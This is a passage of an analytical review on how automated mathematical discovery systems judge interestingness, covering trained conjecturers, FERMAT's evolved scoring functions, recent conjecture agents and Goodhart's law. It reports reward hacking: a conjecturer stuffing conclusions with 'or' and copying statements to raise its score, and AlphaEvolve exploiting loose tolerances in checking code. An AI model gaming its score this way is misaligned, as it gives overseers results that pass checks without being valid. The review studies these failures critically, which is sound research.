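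This may be a fault of the measures. If a theorem connects two distant fields and others then build on the connection, the fields will look close by the time anyone measures them. Recognising the first connection between two fields would require dates, and Gangloff does not run that test. A discovery program that used the ratio alone might therefore overlook some of the results that mathematicians admire most.

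### From useful exercises to interesting theorems

Most of these experiments measured how much the invented statements helped a prover, not how interesting they were. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) also measured usefulness rather than interestingness. Its program found tens of thousands of theorems during its own proof searches and reused them as goals and lemmas. The lemmas also helped a separate language model find proofs. This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of uses inside the program's own library, but it doesn't show that the lemmas are interesting.

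How serious the failures look depends on the goal. Without the Guide, the ceiling on solved problems fell by perhaps 1.6 points, but a conjecturer that put "or" in more than 80% of its conclusions would have been close to useless for filling a library with theorems worth reading. The difference is even clearer with the copying conjecturer, because a library gains nothing from a theorem it already has, while a prover may gain something from more practice on it.

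The conjecturer's behaviour is the finding that carries over best. These experiments show that training can find an easy way to raise a score, even when the models are modest in size and show no sign of planning, and that the result can be hard to predict. Copying was foreseeable from the definition of the reward, but few people would have guessed from "solved in one attempt out of eight" that the conjecturer would fill its conclusions with "or".

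The success of the remedies carries over less well to a program that explores mathematics freely, because it has no list of unsolved problems to direct it. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the conjecturer had such a list, and the Guide gave most weight to whether a statement would help with a particular problem on it. The variant closest to free exploration, which had no target problem and no Guide, gave no benefit. This doesn't prove that its theorems were dull, since the researchers tested only whether they helped with problems the conjecturer had never seen. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the theorems to mathematicians, but they don't report doing so, and neither does *CompassPlay*.

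### Would the Guide hold under longer training?

Over 200 rounds, the conjecturer received more than 200,000 requests for statements, and the Guide's average score started high and stayed high. This could mean that the Guide is hard to exploit, or that the conjecturer had learned to produce statements that the Guide scores too highly.

The lengths of the conclusions and the share containing "or" are a check independent of the Guide's own ratings, and both stayed normal. But these measures are closely related to the flaws that the Guide is instructed to penalise. The absence of those flaws shows that the patch worked, but the conjecturer may still have found another way to make statements artificially difficult. For instance, the complexity rating covers only the conclusion, so a conjecturer could move the clutter into the assumptions. As long as the proof needed every assumption, the statement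 would not lose the point for redundancy.

Another reason for caution is that, without the Guide, the conjecturer wrote acceptable statements for a long time before "or" came to dominate them. With the Guide, no such collapse appeared in about eight million outputs, but the conjecturer could take longer to exploit a subtler weakness. Training for ten times as long would be a much harder test of the Guide.

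Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of statement that helps will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the Guide too, for example by rewarding it for giving high scores to statements that soon lead to a solution of the target problem. This would tie its scores to the real goal, although it would sometimes be rewarded for statements that came just before a solution but didn't contribute to it.

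Interestingness has no equivalent of solving the target problem to learn from. The nearest substitute would be for mathematicians to repeatedly rate the statements that the Guide scores highest, looking for any kind of flaw, not only those listed in its instructions. If their ratings fell while the Guide's stayed the same, the conjecturer would have found a weakness in the Guide's scoring.

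## An experiment that searches for the measure of interest itself

In the training experiments, researchers wrote the score and a conjecturer learned to satisfy it. Tsoukalas and colleagues automated the writing of the score. A language model writes programs that measure interest, a discovery program uses each one to explore mathematics, and the ones that lead to the most known mathematics become examples for the language model's next attempts. This takes some of the guesswork out of choosing a proxy, but the amount of known mathematics, which decides which measure is best, is itself a proxy.

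### FERMAT and its rules

The discovery program works in FERMAT, a software environment that generalises HR. FERMAT stores everything the program has produced in a graph, with an arrow from each definition to whatever the program has built from it. At each step the program applies a rule that adds a definition or a conjecture, or tries to settle a conjecture. It has nine rules for definitions and four for conjectures. The automatic prover Z3 has two seconds to try each conjecture in number theory.

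The "exists" rule removes a variable from a relation by requiring only that some value of it works. It can turn "y = x × z" into "y = x × z for some z", which means "x divides y". The "specialise" rule fixes a variable at a particular value. Fixing x at 2 in "x divides y" gives the even numbers. With these and a few other rules, the program can get from counting to the primes in five steps.

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
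|---|---|---|
| Iterate | adding 1 | addition |
| Iterate | addition, starting from 0 | multiplication |
| Exists | y = x × z, dropping z | x divides y |
| Size | x divides y, counting the values of x | number of divisors of y |
| Specialise | number of divisors, fixed at 2 | the primes |

As with HR, the last two steps can produce the numbers with fourteen divisors almost as easily as the primes, so the program needs a way to rank the primes higher.

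### An inner score and an outer score

The inner score supplies that reason. It is a function I(m, S) that assigns a number to an item m in the context of the current theory S. The program uses it in two places at every step.

1. It scores all the definitions in the graph and draws a few at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. It lists the rules it could apply to them and keeps a random sample of the options.
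3. It tries out each option and scores the item that would result.
4. It picks one option at random, again favouring high scores, and adds the result to the theory.

The outer score of the inner measure, I, is the average number of points the program earns in a 60-second episode. The program earns one point whenever it produces an item on a prepared list and nothing for any other item. Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures in number theory, mostly from a training book for the American olympiad team, ranging from the fact that every number divides itself to the Goldbach conjecture. A second list has 67 entries about the finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

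The inner score is a short Python function with no access to the list. It can use features such as the number of rules behind an item, its age, its known examples, and how many other items the program has built from it.

### Evolving the scoring functions

Tsoukalas and colleagues' search method, EvoAbstract, keeps four separate populations of scoring functions. In each round, GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best functions from one population and writes two new ones, and the program tests each in 16 episodes. A run of 64 rounds therefore tests 128 functions. Every eight rounds, the model also looks for useful pieces of code in the successful functions and stores them in a library for later use. FunSearch, an earlier method used for comparison, works the same way but has no library.

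The table gives the average number of list entries found per episode, with standard deviations in brackets. The simplest starting point contains only zero, the successor function (adding 1) and equality. The arithmetic starting point already includes addition, multiplication and divisibility. The third is the finite field.

| Inner score | Arithmetic | Zero, successor, equality | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
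| Random choice | 4.44 (2.23) | 4.68 (2.25) | 2.33 (1.20) |
| Five HR measures, equal weights | 5.93 (2.82) | 6.57 (2.45) | 3.93 (2.82) |
| Comprehensibility | 8.55 (3.22) | 8.23 (2.84) | 5.38 (1.89) |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 functions | 6.46 (1.98) | 5.26 (1.11) | 2.36 (0.40) |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 functions | 9.45 (3.44) | 8.21 (4.09) | 3.50 (1.87) |
| FunSearch | 22.41 (2.68) | 10.23 (1.70) | 11.34 (4.09) |
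| EvoAbstract | 23.98 (10.50) | 9.62 (2.97) | 9.82 (4.83) |

The standard deviations measure different kinds of variation. For random choice, the HR measures and the best GPT-4o function, they measure variation between episodes. For the GPT-4o average, they measure variation between functions, and for the last two rows, they measure variation between the best functions from four separate runs.

Evolution clearly helped on the arithmetic start, where the evolved functions found more than two and a half times as many entries as comprehensibility, HR's preference for concepts that take few steps to construct. They still found only 24 entries, or 13% of the list. The program reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors from the simplest start, and also reached powers and primes from arithmetic. In the finite field, it defined x + x + x but never conjectured that this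 is always zero. It had trouble with conjectures in general. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition.

FunSearch's lead of 2.0 points over comprehensibility on the simplest start is less certain. The number of finds per episode has a standard deviation of about 3, so an average over 16 episodes has a standard error of about 0.75. If all 128 functions in a run were equally good, the luckiest would still appear about 1.9 points better than it was. Retesting the winning functions in fresh episodes would have removed this bias, but Tsoukalas and colleagues do not state whether they did so. The lead on the arithmetic start is about 14 points, which is far too large to come from this kind of luck.

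The comparison may also make evolution look better than it is, because some of the hand-written scores are weak. The printed formula for novelty scores a concept higher when more items share its examples, which is the reverse of novelty. If the code uses the same formula, the error also weakens the equally weighted combination.

### Did the library help?

EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by 1.57 points on the arithmetic start, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.4, because each method had only four runs and the results varied widely. FunSearch led on the other two starts, also by margins well within the noise. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the library improves the final result.

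On those two starts, EvoAbstract found good functions sooner and then levelled off, while FunSearch kept improving. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in". Once the library contains certain pieces of code, the language model keeps recombining them and produces less variety.

So the ranking of the two methods depends partly on when the search stops. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Evolution or Illusion?* for three evolutionary methods on five optimisation tasks. On one task, the method that looked worst with one starting seed was the best with forty.

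It is also unclear whether evolution is necessary. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that asking a model for many independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with far fewer tokens. The GPT-4o rows give a rough version of that comparison, and there independent attempts did much worse than evolution, with a best score of 9.45 on arithmetic. But GPT-4o is a different model and had half as many attempts as the evolutionary methods, so a fair comparison would give GPT-4o-mini 128 independent attempts.

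### What the scoring functions overrated

GPT-4o's functions did little better than random choice on average, although its prompt asked for a balanced measure of what mathematicians would find interesting. One function that Tsoukalas and colleagues print shows why. It adds up

- 0.4 × ln(1 + depth) / (1 + number of variables),
- 0.3 × parents × children / (1 + number of inputs used to construct it),
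- 0.2 / (1 + number of types in its examples), and
- 0.01 if the item is a proved theorem,

and cuts off the total at 1. Depth is the number of layers of rules behind an item, its parents are the items it comes from directly, and its children are those the program has built from it.

A definition with one parent and one input gains 0.15 each time the program builds something from it. After seven uses it has the highest possible score, regardless of what it defines. The program then selects it more often and builds more children from it. New items have no children yet, so among them the deeper ones mostly score higher. Proving a theorem adds 0.01, while adding a second layer of rules to a one-variable concept adds 0.08.

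Tsoukalas and colleagues report that functions of this sort gave high scores to irrelevant early items, and that each step then led further from the list. With this function, the program produced increasingly convoluted objects. This is an example of causal Goodhart. Many important concepts in a library written by people have long histories and many descendants, but here the program could create both for any object.

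The evolved functions share some of this weakness. The best ones rated equality too highly, and the program filled its theory with redundant or vacuous statements. A statement such as "every number that equals both 1 and 2 is prime" is vacuous because it is true only for lack of any such number.

The best EvoAbstract function from the simplest start suggests one reason. Its largest weight goes to "influence", which is the number of an item's ancestors and descendants divided by the size of the theory. Equality is present from the beginning and can be used in almost anything, so it quickly gains descendants, including every pointless statement about it.

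The outer score put little pressure on the program to correct this. Equality is useful early on, when the program needs it to reach the first entries on the list, and an episode lasts only a minute. Vacuous statements take up time but don't lower the score. They probably do more harm later, since many entries depend on primality, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that by the time the program reached primality, the theory was too large for the program to pursue it properly. A function selected for one-minute episodes could therefore work poorly in an hour-long run.

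The functions are also harder to interpret than they look. Tsoukalas and colleagues prefer programs to neural networks because people can read them, and EvoAbstract's code is divided into named parts. One part, called a uniqueness score, counts the examples of a concept that are not also non-examples and divides by the number of examples plus one. Since nothing should be both an example and a non-example, the score for n distinct examples is n / (n + 1), which rises with n whether or not the concept is unique.

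### Rediscovery as a proxy

Counting rediscoveries has several advantages. A computer can check exactly whether an item is on the list, so the score doesn't depend on a judge whom the program could learn to please. Textbook authors had already chosen the entries as worth teaching. The program also can't alter the list or earn points by padding a proof.

A drawback of this outer score is that it can never give a point to a new concept. Unless someone had put them on the list, HR's refactorable numbers, which mathematicians had also defined independently, would get no points, just like the numbers with fourteen divisors.

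Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, provide terms for the problem. They call the known results that guided a program's design its inspiring set, I, and write V for the valuable items among its output. The creative set is

C = V − I,

the valuable items that the designers did not already have in mind. They argue that a program tailored to produce certain results deserves little credit for producing them, and that it should also generate a reasonable number of valuable new ones. If the list is the inspiring set, FERMAT's outer score counts only the part of V inside I, and C contributes nothing.

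Colton and colleagues say that each of HR's seven production rules was added so that HR could reinvent a classic concept it had previously missed. FERMAT's rules follow HR's, and every entry on its lists can be built from the basic concepts with those rules, so mathematics that needs other kinds of construction cannot appear on them.

The lists also contain duplicates. A program can define the even numbers as those divisible by 2 or as the doubles of other numbers, and Tsoukalas and colleagues included alternatives like these so that the program would get credit for either definition, which gives the search a smoother signal. But as they define the reward, a program that found both definitions would earn two points for one idea, so an inner score could raise the reward by favouring new definitions of old concepts.

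Finally, the outer score counts only the entries the program finds. Suppose one inner score leads to 24 entries and 2,000 dull items, while another leads to 15 entries, ten valuable new concepts and 300 dull items. Evolution would keep the first score because it led to more entries, even though a mathematician would much prefer the theory produced with the second.

### A proxy chosen by another proxy

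The inner score may be a poor guide to the list, which may itself be a poor guide to interestingness. Evolution addresses only the first problem. As Gangloff points out, a measure found this way is still judged by a single criterion, the production of concepts.

Searching for an inner reward can be a sound approach. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) did this for agents in games and simulated robots in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. Their search wrote small programs that rewarded an agent for exploring, and kept those that helped it collect the most of the environment's own reward. They wanted to maximise that outer reward itself, so the only possible mismatch was between it and the inner reward. Mathematics has no such outer reward, so Tsoukalas and colleagues needed the list.

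The second gap could become serious under stronger optimisation. The scoring functions can read an item's examples, so a function could look for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and give the primes the top score. A function that recognised every entry on the list this way would do extremely well without containing any general idea of what makes a concept interesting. The evolved functions in the paper only count examples, so there is no sign that this happened. But a small model wrote only 128 functions per run, and a longer search with a stronger model would be more likely to produce a function that recognises the entries.

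### A test that would tell the difference

A held-out test measures performance on material that played no part in the selection. It matters because the search can overfit, as other evolutionary searches have. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) used private tests to rescore programs that language models had evolved for programming contests. Two of the four search methods had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs improved on the public tests without improving correspondingly on the private ones. On one problem, one method gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

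Tsoukalas and colleagues report no such test for their scoring functions in either the main text or the appendix. They judged the evolved functions by the same lists they had used to select them.

The researchers could run the test by dividing the number theory list in two. The search would award points only for entries in one part, and the researchers would then count how many entries in the other part the winning function finds. A random division would not work, because two definitions of the even numbers could end up in different parts. All versions of a concept, and concepts that follow from it almost immediately, have to stay in the same part. The researchers might, for example, hold out everything about primes and award points for the rest. A general measure should still beat comprehensibility on the primes, while one fitted to the list would lose most of its lead.

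A harder test would move the functions to another field of mathematics. The features describe the graph and not number theory in particular, so a function evolved in number theory should run unchanged in the finite field. The share of its advantage that survives is

(score of the transferred function − score of random choice) / (score of functions evolved there − score of random choice).

In the finite field, random choice scores 2.33 and FunSearch scores 11.34. If functions evolved in number theory scored 10 there, they would keep 85% of FunSearch's advantage over random choice, which would be good evidence of a general measure. If they scored 5.38, they would keep 34% and do no better than comprehensibility, a measure that did not have to be evolved.

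This test would take a little over an hour on 64 processors, which can evaluate one function in 64 episodes in about two minutes. Tsoukalas and colleagues had 16 winning functions from number theory and 8 from the finite field, counting both search methods. Testing the 16 in the finite field and the 8 from both number theory starts would take 32 evaluations. The code is public as trishullab's *Fermat*, so other researchers could repeat the search and run the test themselves.

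Passing both tests would show that a function generalises to textbook mathematics it was not selected on, but not that it can recognise a valuable new concept, since every held-out entry is also well known. GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on text about all of them, and may therefore have written functions that suit textbook concepts.

To test the measure on new concepts, mathematicians would have to rate items that are not on any list. Colton and colleagues' account of fine-tuning suggests a design. They call a piece of input knowledge fine-tuned if it helps a program reproduce known items more than it helps it generate valuable new ones. Here, that knowledge would be the scoring function. Researchers would run FERMAT with an evolved function and with comprehensibility, take the 50 highest-scoring unlisted items from each theory, remove duplicates, and ask number theorists to rate them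 without knowing which function had produced them. If the evolved function found many more listed items than comprehensibility did, but its unlisted items were rated no higher, it would be fine-tuned to the list.

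## Observations of current research agents and of mathematical practice

FERMAT could earn points only for mathematics that people already knew. The conjecture-making agents of 2026 are supposed to produce new statements, so they need another way to decide which ones to keep. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, report that AI systems usually generate many conjectures, most of them trivial, already known or false, and human experts decide which are worth pursuing. Three recent systems do more of this selection themselves.

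### How three agents choose their conjectures

In *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), some language-model agents propose conjectures and others criticise them. The agent in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (November 2026) maps how earlier theorems build on one another and looks for a next step. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) starts from problems that a mathematician had already published as worth solving.

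| System | Who selected the conjectures | Who evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| MECA | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in one test, a prover running a newer model in the other |
| Theorem-graph agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | three other language models and one mathematician |
| PatternMiner | a language-model agent, within problems that people had chosen | the researchers, who report theorems but no ratings of interest |

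MECA starts from published papers or a broad open problem. It finds the closest known result and assesses what a new statement would add to it. A critic rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial parameter changes, which should rule out most statements about numbers with exactly k divisors.

MECA then looks for arguments that establish part of the conjecture. In one example, it tries to show that two optimisation methods take nearly the same step from a given point. If the curvature that the first method uses is at least μ, and the second method's curvature differs from it by at most ε, the distance between the two end points is at most ε/μ times the length of the second step. The argument works only if both steps stay inside the region where the curvature bounds hold, so MECA records that condition as a gap. It keeps a conjecture if the arguments establish a non-routine part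 and leave one to three precise gaps.

This criterion is stricter than being barely provable, since a statement has to be partly understood as well as difficult. MECA's rubric also sets a minimum for each quality, including value beyond known results. HR's weighted sum had no minimums, so a high score on one measure could make up for a low score on another. However, MECA still relies on a language model to judge whether a conjecture meets each minimum.

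To test MECA, Long and colleagues chose 20 papers that appeared after 2023 and hid them from the system. For each paper, MECA received anonymised summaries of seven earlier papers and could propose up to three conjectures. An evaluator picked the conjecture closest to the hidden paper's main result and scored it out of 100. MECA averaged 69.0, compared with 48.0 for a simpler method that drafted, audited and revised its conjectures.

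GPT-5.5 proposed, criticised and marked MECA's conjectures. It also wrote the simpler method's conjectures, so general leniency towards its own work would not explain the difference between the two methods. But its marking may favour the kind of statement that MECA's critics encourage, which could explain some of the difference. Long and colleagues also do not rule out that some of the hidden papers were in GPT-5.5's training data. Like FERMAT's list, the test gives no credit for a good conjecture that differs from what people published.

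The second test was more independent. QED, a separate proving system that ran a newer model, had up to five hours for each of 100 conjectures from MECA. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to faults in the statements, such as missing assumptions. Most of the conjectures were therefore clear enough to work on, but a dull conjecture can be just as clear and hard. MECA had already set aside anything its own prover could settle, yet QED settled 46 of the conjectures that remained, so whether a conjecture counts as "unresolved" depends heavily on the prover. Neither test involved asking mathematicians whether the conjectures were interesting.

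The theorem-graph agent begins with a seed paper and follows citations in both directions. It records each relevant theorem's setting, assumptions and conclusion, and links two theorems if one builds on the other. Each link describes what changed and what new idea made the change possible. The agent drafts conjectures from the patterns in these links, discards any it finds in the literature, and chooses one of the rest.

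One seed paper concerns Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually return to the original pattern, apart from a shift. An agent without the graph proposed a refinement for rectangular blocks of relabelled positions. The agent with the graph found an older theorem about a family of related games and proposed a statement that covers both results. The judges preferred the broader conjecture.

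Three language models made 90 comparisons between the two agents' conjectures across 30 seed papers. They preferred the graph agent's conjecture 50 times and the other agent's 29 times, with 11 ties, so the graph agent won 63% of the decided comparisons. Treating every comparison as independent gives p = 0.02, but models judging the same pair may make the same mistakes. Counting each seed paper once gives much weaker evidence (p = 0.13). A mathematician who had written 12 of the seed papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the graph agent's in 8 cases. Choosing at random would favour the graph agent in at least 8 of the 12 cases about one time in five.

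Here the selector and the judges were different models, although one judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, came from the same family as the selector. All three judges favoured the graph agent by similar margins. They tended to rate its conjectures as more significant but less plausible. Nobody had proved any of these conjectures when the paper appeared. The researchers acknowledge that such judges may favour conjectures that merely sound ambitious. They also expect rewarding ambition alone to produce implausible claims, and rewarding provability alone to produce routine ones. The experiment did not test these predictions, because the researchers did not train the agent on the judges' verdicts.

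### Borrowing worth from a list of problems

PatternMiner worked on five problems from Richard Stanley's 2000 survey of algebraic combinatorics, a field that often explains algebraic quantities by finding something they count. Zeng and colleagues chose these problems partly because mathematicians widely agree that they are interesting. For each problem, the agent computes examples, trains a small model to predict some property of them, and examines what the model relies on. It turns the pattern it finds into a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. It also checks whether known results already imply the conjecture and assesses whether settling it would clarify the area.

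PatternMiner produced new theorems on four of the five problems. One of the theorems settled two conjectures from another team's 2026 paper, which is good evidence that at least some mathematicians wanted the answer.

The other results are harder to assess because PatternMiner often answered a different question from Stanley's. For example, Stanley asked what certain whole numbers count, whereas the agent studied when those numbers are zero. Zeng and colleagues identified 67 instances of five common patterns in the agent's work, and in 17 of these the agent had shifted to a different question. Mathematicians do this too, often sensibly, but a narrower version of an interesting question is not necessarily interesting.

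A result can also lose much of its interest soon after a program finds it. On another problem, PatternMiner proved restrictions on the smallest possible counterexample to a conjecture. OpenAI then proved the conjecture, which means no counterexample exists.

At one point the agent was looking for zeros that a family of tests could detect only by using many dimensions. It searched for cases that needed five dimensions, then six, then seven, much like the program that proves one theorem about numbers with five divisors and then another about numbers with seven. It continued until the researchers told it to find a general construction. It found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

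Zeng and colleagues describe this as a repetitive loop. They do not attribute it to a score, and PatternMiner was not training on one. Dull sequences of results are therefore not in themselves evidence of Goodhart's law, since a program can also produce them by failing to look for the general theorem.

### Ratings before and after the work

The judges rated the graph agent's conjectures before anyone had tried to develop them. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, tested how reliable such early ratings are in research on language technology, not mathematics. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a four-page paper on it. Other experts reviewed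 the papers without knowing whether each idea had come from a person or a model.

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality; p < 0.05). The model's ideas lost their initial lead, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of the measures.

Noise in the early ratings would not by itself explain why one group fell further than the other. More likely, the model's ideas had qualities that impressed reviewers on paper but did not lead to good research. A language model judging conjectures could make the same mistake, and so could a mathematician who spends ten minutes on each one.

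The effect may well differ in size in mathematics. An idea for an experiment is usually disappointing if it doesn't work, but a false conjecture can lead to an interesting counterexample. To measure the effect, researchers could ask mathematicians to rate conjectures from people and from agents, assign some of the conjectures at random for several weeks of work, and have other mathematicians rate the results.

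### Exploits in scoring code

Some well-known reports of AI systems exploiting a mathematical score concern a goal other than interestingness. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that human-written code scores highest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Burtsev and colleagues, it rediscovered the best-known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

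Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the code checked a continuous condition only at discrete points, and others because the scoring relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

Tao described on his blog a task to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first version of the checking code treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so that the differences between their distances fell within this tolerance. The researchers learned to prevent such exploits by using exact arithmetic or by giving credit only for what they could prove. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round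 a corner in a corridor, they counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

These are clear cases of Goodhart's law, but the problem was that AlphaEvolve's output was invalid, not that it was uninteresting. A person had already decided that the polygon was worth finding. The researchers could fix the problem by writing a stricter test of the same property because success had an exact definition. Interestingness has no exact definition that would allow a similar repair. The exploits therefore show how readily a search finds gaps in a score, but not how often a measure of interest has such gaps.

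### Large numbers of results

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that they contained 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI gave the model these problems, so the list stood in for the model's own judgment of what was worth proving.

The first faults people found were mathematical errors. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Liu expects that many of the results, if correct, would be publishable in top journals. This record is far better than one would expect from a program that generates its own statements at random, and much of the credit belongs to the people who posed the problems.

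However, a problem's inclusion on a list is an imperfect guide to its worth. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI systems solved several of them in January 2026. Liu reports that one of those solved turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while others were open but minor.

A problem's fame is also an unreliable guide to its interest. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed, and Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu considers this less interesting than the version without a force, which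 is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both results are real achievements, but they show that questions grouped under the same famous name can differ greatly in interest.

The number of papers has become a problem too. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and *Times Higher Education* reported that they rose to 42,152 in October despite the limit. These figures cover all fields, not only mathematics. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) says that several journals have stopped evaluating new manuscripts because automated submissions overwhelmed them.

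Some of the thin papers are probably another case of Goodhart's law, with authors writing to raise their publication counts. But arXiv gave AI as the reason for the limit, and making papers easier to write would increase the number of thin ones even if nobody's incentives had changed.

### Choosing problems when proofs are plentiful

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, applies Goodhart's law to mathematics as a profession. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, train students and understand the world. In the past these goals tended to advance together. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other people then learned and found useful elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for progress on the other goals.

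Tao expects AI to weaken this relation for two reasons. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to announce. This is an informed prediction, since Tao does not measure how closely the goals used to align or how far they have diverged.

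Similarly, Lehalle argues that mathematicians singled out the Navier–Stokes problem because they expected to learn a great deal on the way to a solution, and that they would not learn those things from a long machine-checked proof. If so, a problem's value depended partly on who would solve it and how. The link between solving a problem and learning from it could then break down, as did the relation that the Bank of England relied on.

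Tao's remedy is to give less credit for producing proofs and more for making them part of mathematics. Once a proof exists, people still have to verify, explain and referee it, and eventually work it into textbooks. He suggests that mathematicians should not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has checked the proof. This would slow the flood of papers, but it would give mathematicians little help in choosing problems. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that Tao's stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove.

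Lehalle treats the choice of problem as central. Most mathematical papers do not solve famous problems, so their authors have to persuade referees that the question is worth asking. In one case from Lehalle's experience, much of the discussion with the journal was about whether to split a paper into a theoretical part and an application, and nobody questioned the proofs. Lehalle wants authors to state why they chose a problem and which steps of the proof others could strengthen or reuse.

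Lehalle also argues that a machine cannot find important new problems by itself, because this requires an awareness of what lies outside existing formal models. That conclusion is too strong, because although a program that could instantly tell whether any statement was true would still need a way to choose statements, the choice would not necessarily have to be made by a person. The graph agent already forms conjectures from the literature it reads, and the mathematician who judged them preferred them to the other agent's in two-thirds of cases. It remains to be seen whether such conjectures turn out to be important.

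A list of solved problems can miss important work, as an older example shows. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained which equations have such solutions and why. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Abel's proof has been largely forgotten, whereas Galois's ideas transformed algebra. A program rewarded only for crossing problems off a list would have gained nothing by looking for Galois's theory once it had Abel's proof.

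### When people adopt the metric as their own

So far, the goal has been fixed and the question has been whether a proxy tracks it. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how the goal itself can change. People start with rich values that are hard to put into words, then enter a setting that offers a simplified version, often a number, and gradually come to care about that version instead. For example, a researcher who wanted to understand something may end up wanting citations.

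Someone whose values have been captured by a metric no longer sees a gap between the metric and what matters, whereas the managers of the Soviet nail factory could know that the country needed other nails.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth largely agrees with Nguyen's argument but thinks it is incomplete. Every proxy leaves something out, yet proxies can still be useful when the true value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

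In Neth's model, which comes from earlier work on AI alignment, the true value depends on several features of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature takes resources, which are limited. If optimisation settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature not included in the proxy must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, moving resources from such a feature to one that is included would raise the proxy further.

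Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Neth's example is much like the earlier one with the circle. The true value is x + y and the proxy is x, but the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature can fall below zero. Maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and x of about 4.25. The true value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it is x = y = 2.

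Neth then gives a condition that guarantees eventual harm. Some feature that the proxy ignores must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. Neth's example is a department that maximises its number of publications. The count may be a useful guide at first, but eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper. If papers with no significance are worse than what the department produces now, no number of them will make up for the loss.

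Neth thus supports Nguyen's worry, but allows that a proxy may be fine if people do not optimise it too hard. A plausible precaution is to stop when the true value starts to fall, build a better proxy and begin again. People can do this only if they can tell whether things are getting better or worse. Value capture is dangerous because it can take away that ability. Neth's model omits this possibility because its true value never changes.

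The problem is especially awkward if interestingness means whatever mathematicians choose to state, keep and study. If they gradually adopt a language model's ratings as their own standard, their choices will agree with the ratings, and the ratings will appear to measure interest better than before.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. In Gangloff's data, the judge ranked a main result of a Mathlib file above another theorem in about 76% of pairs. If contributors began choosing half of their main results by taking the theorems the judge rated highest, those theorems would win almost every comparison. The overall figure would rise to about 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 100% = 88%, even though the judge had not changed.

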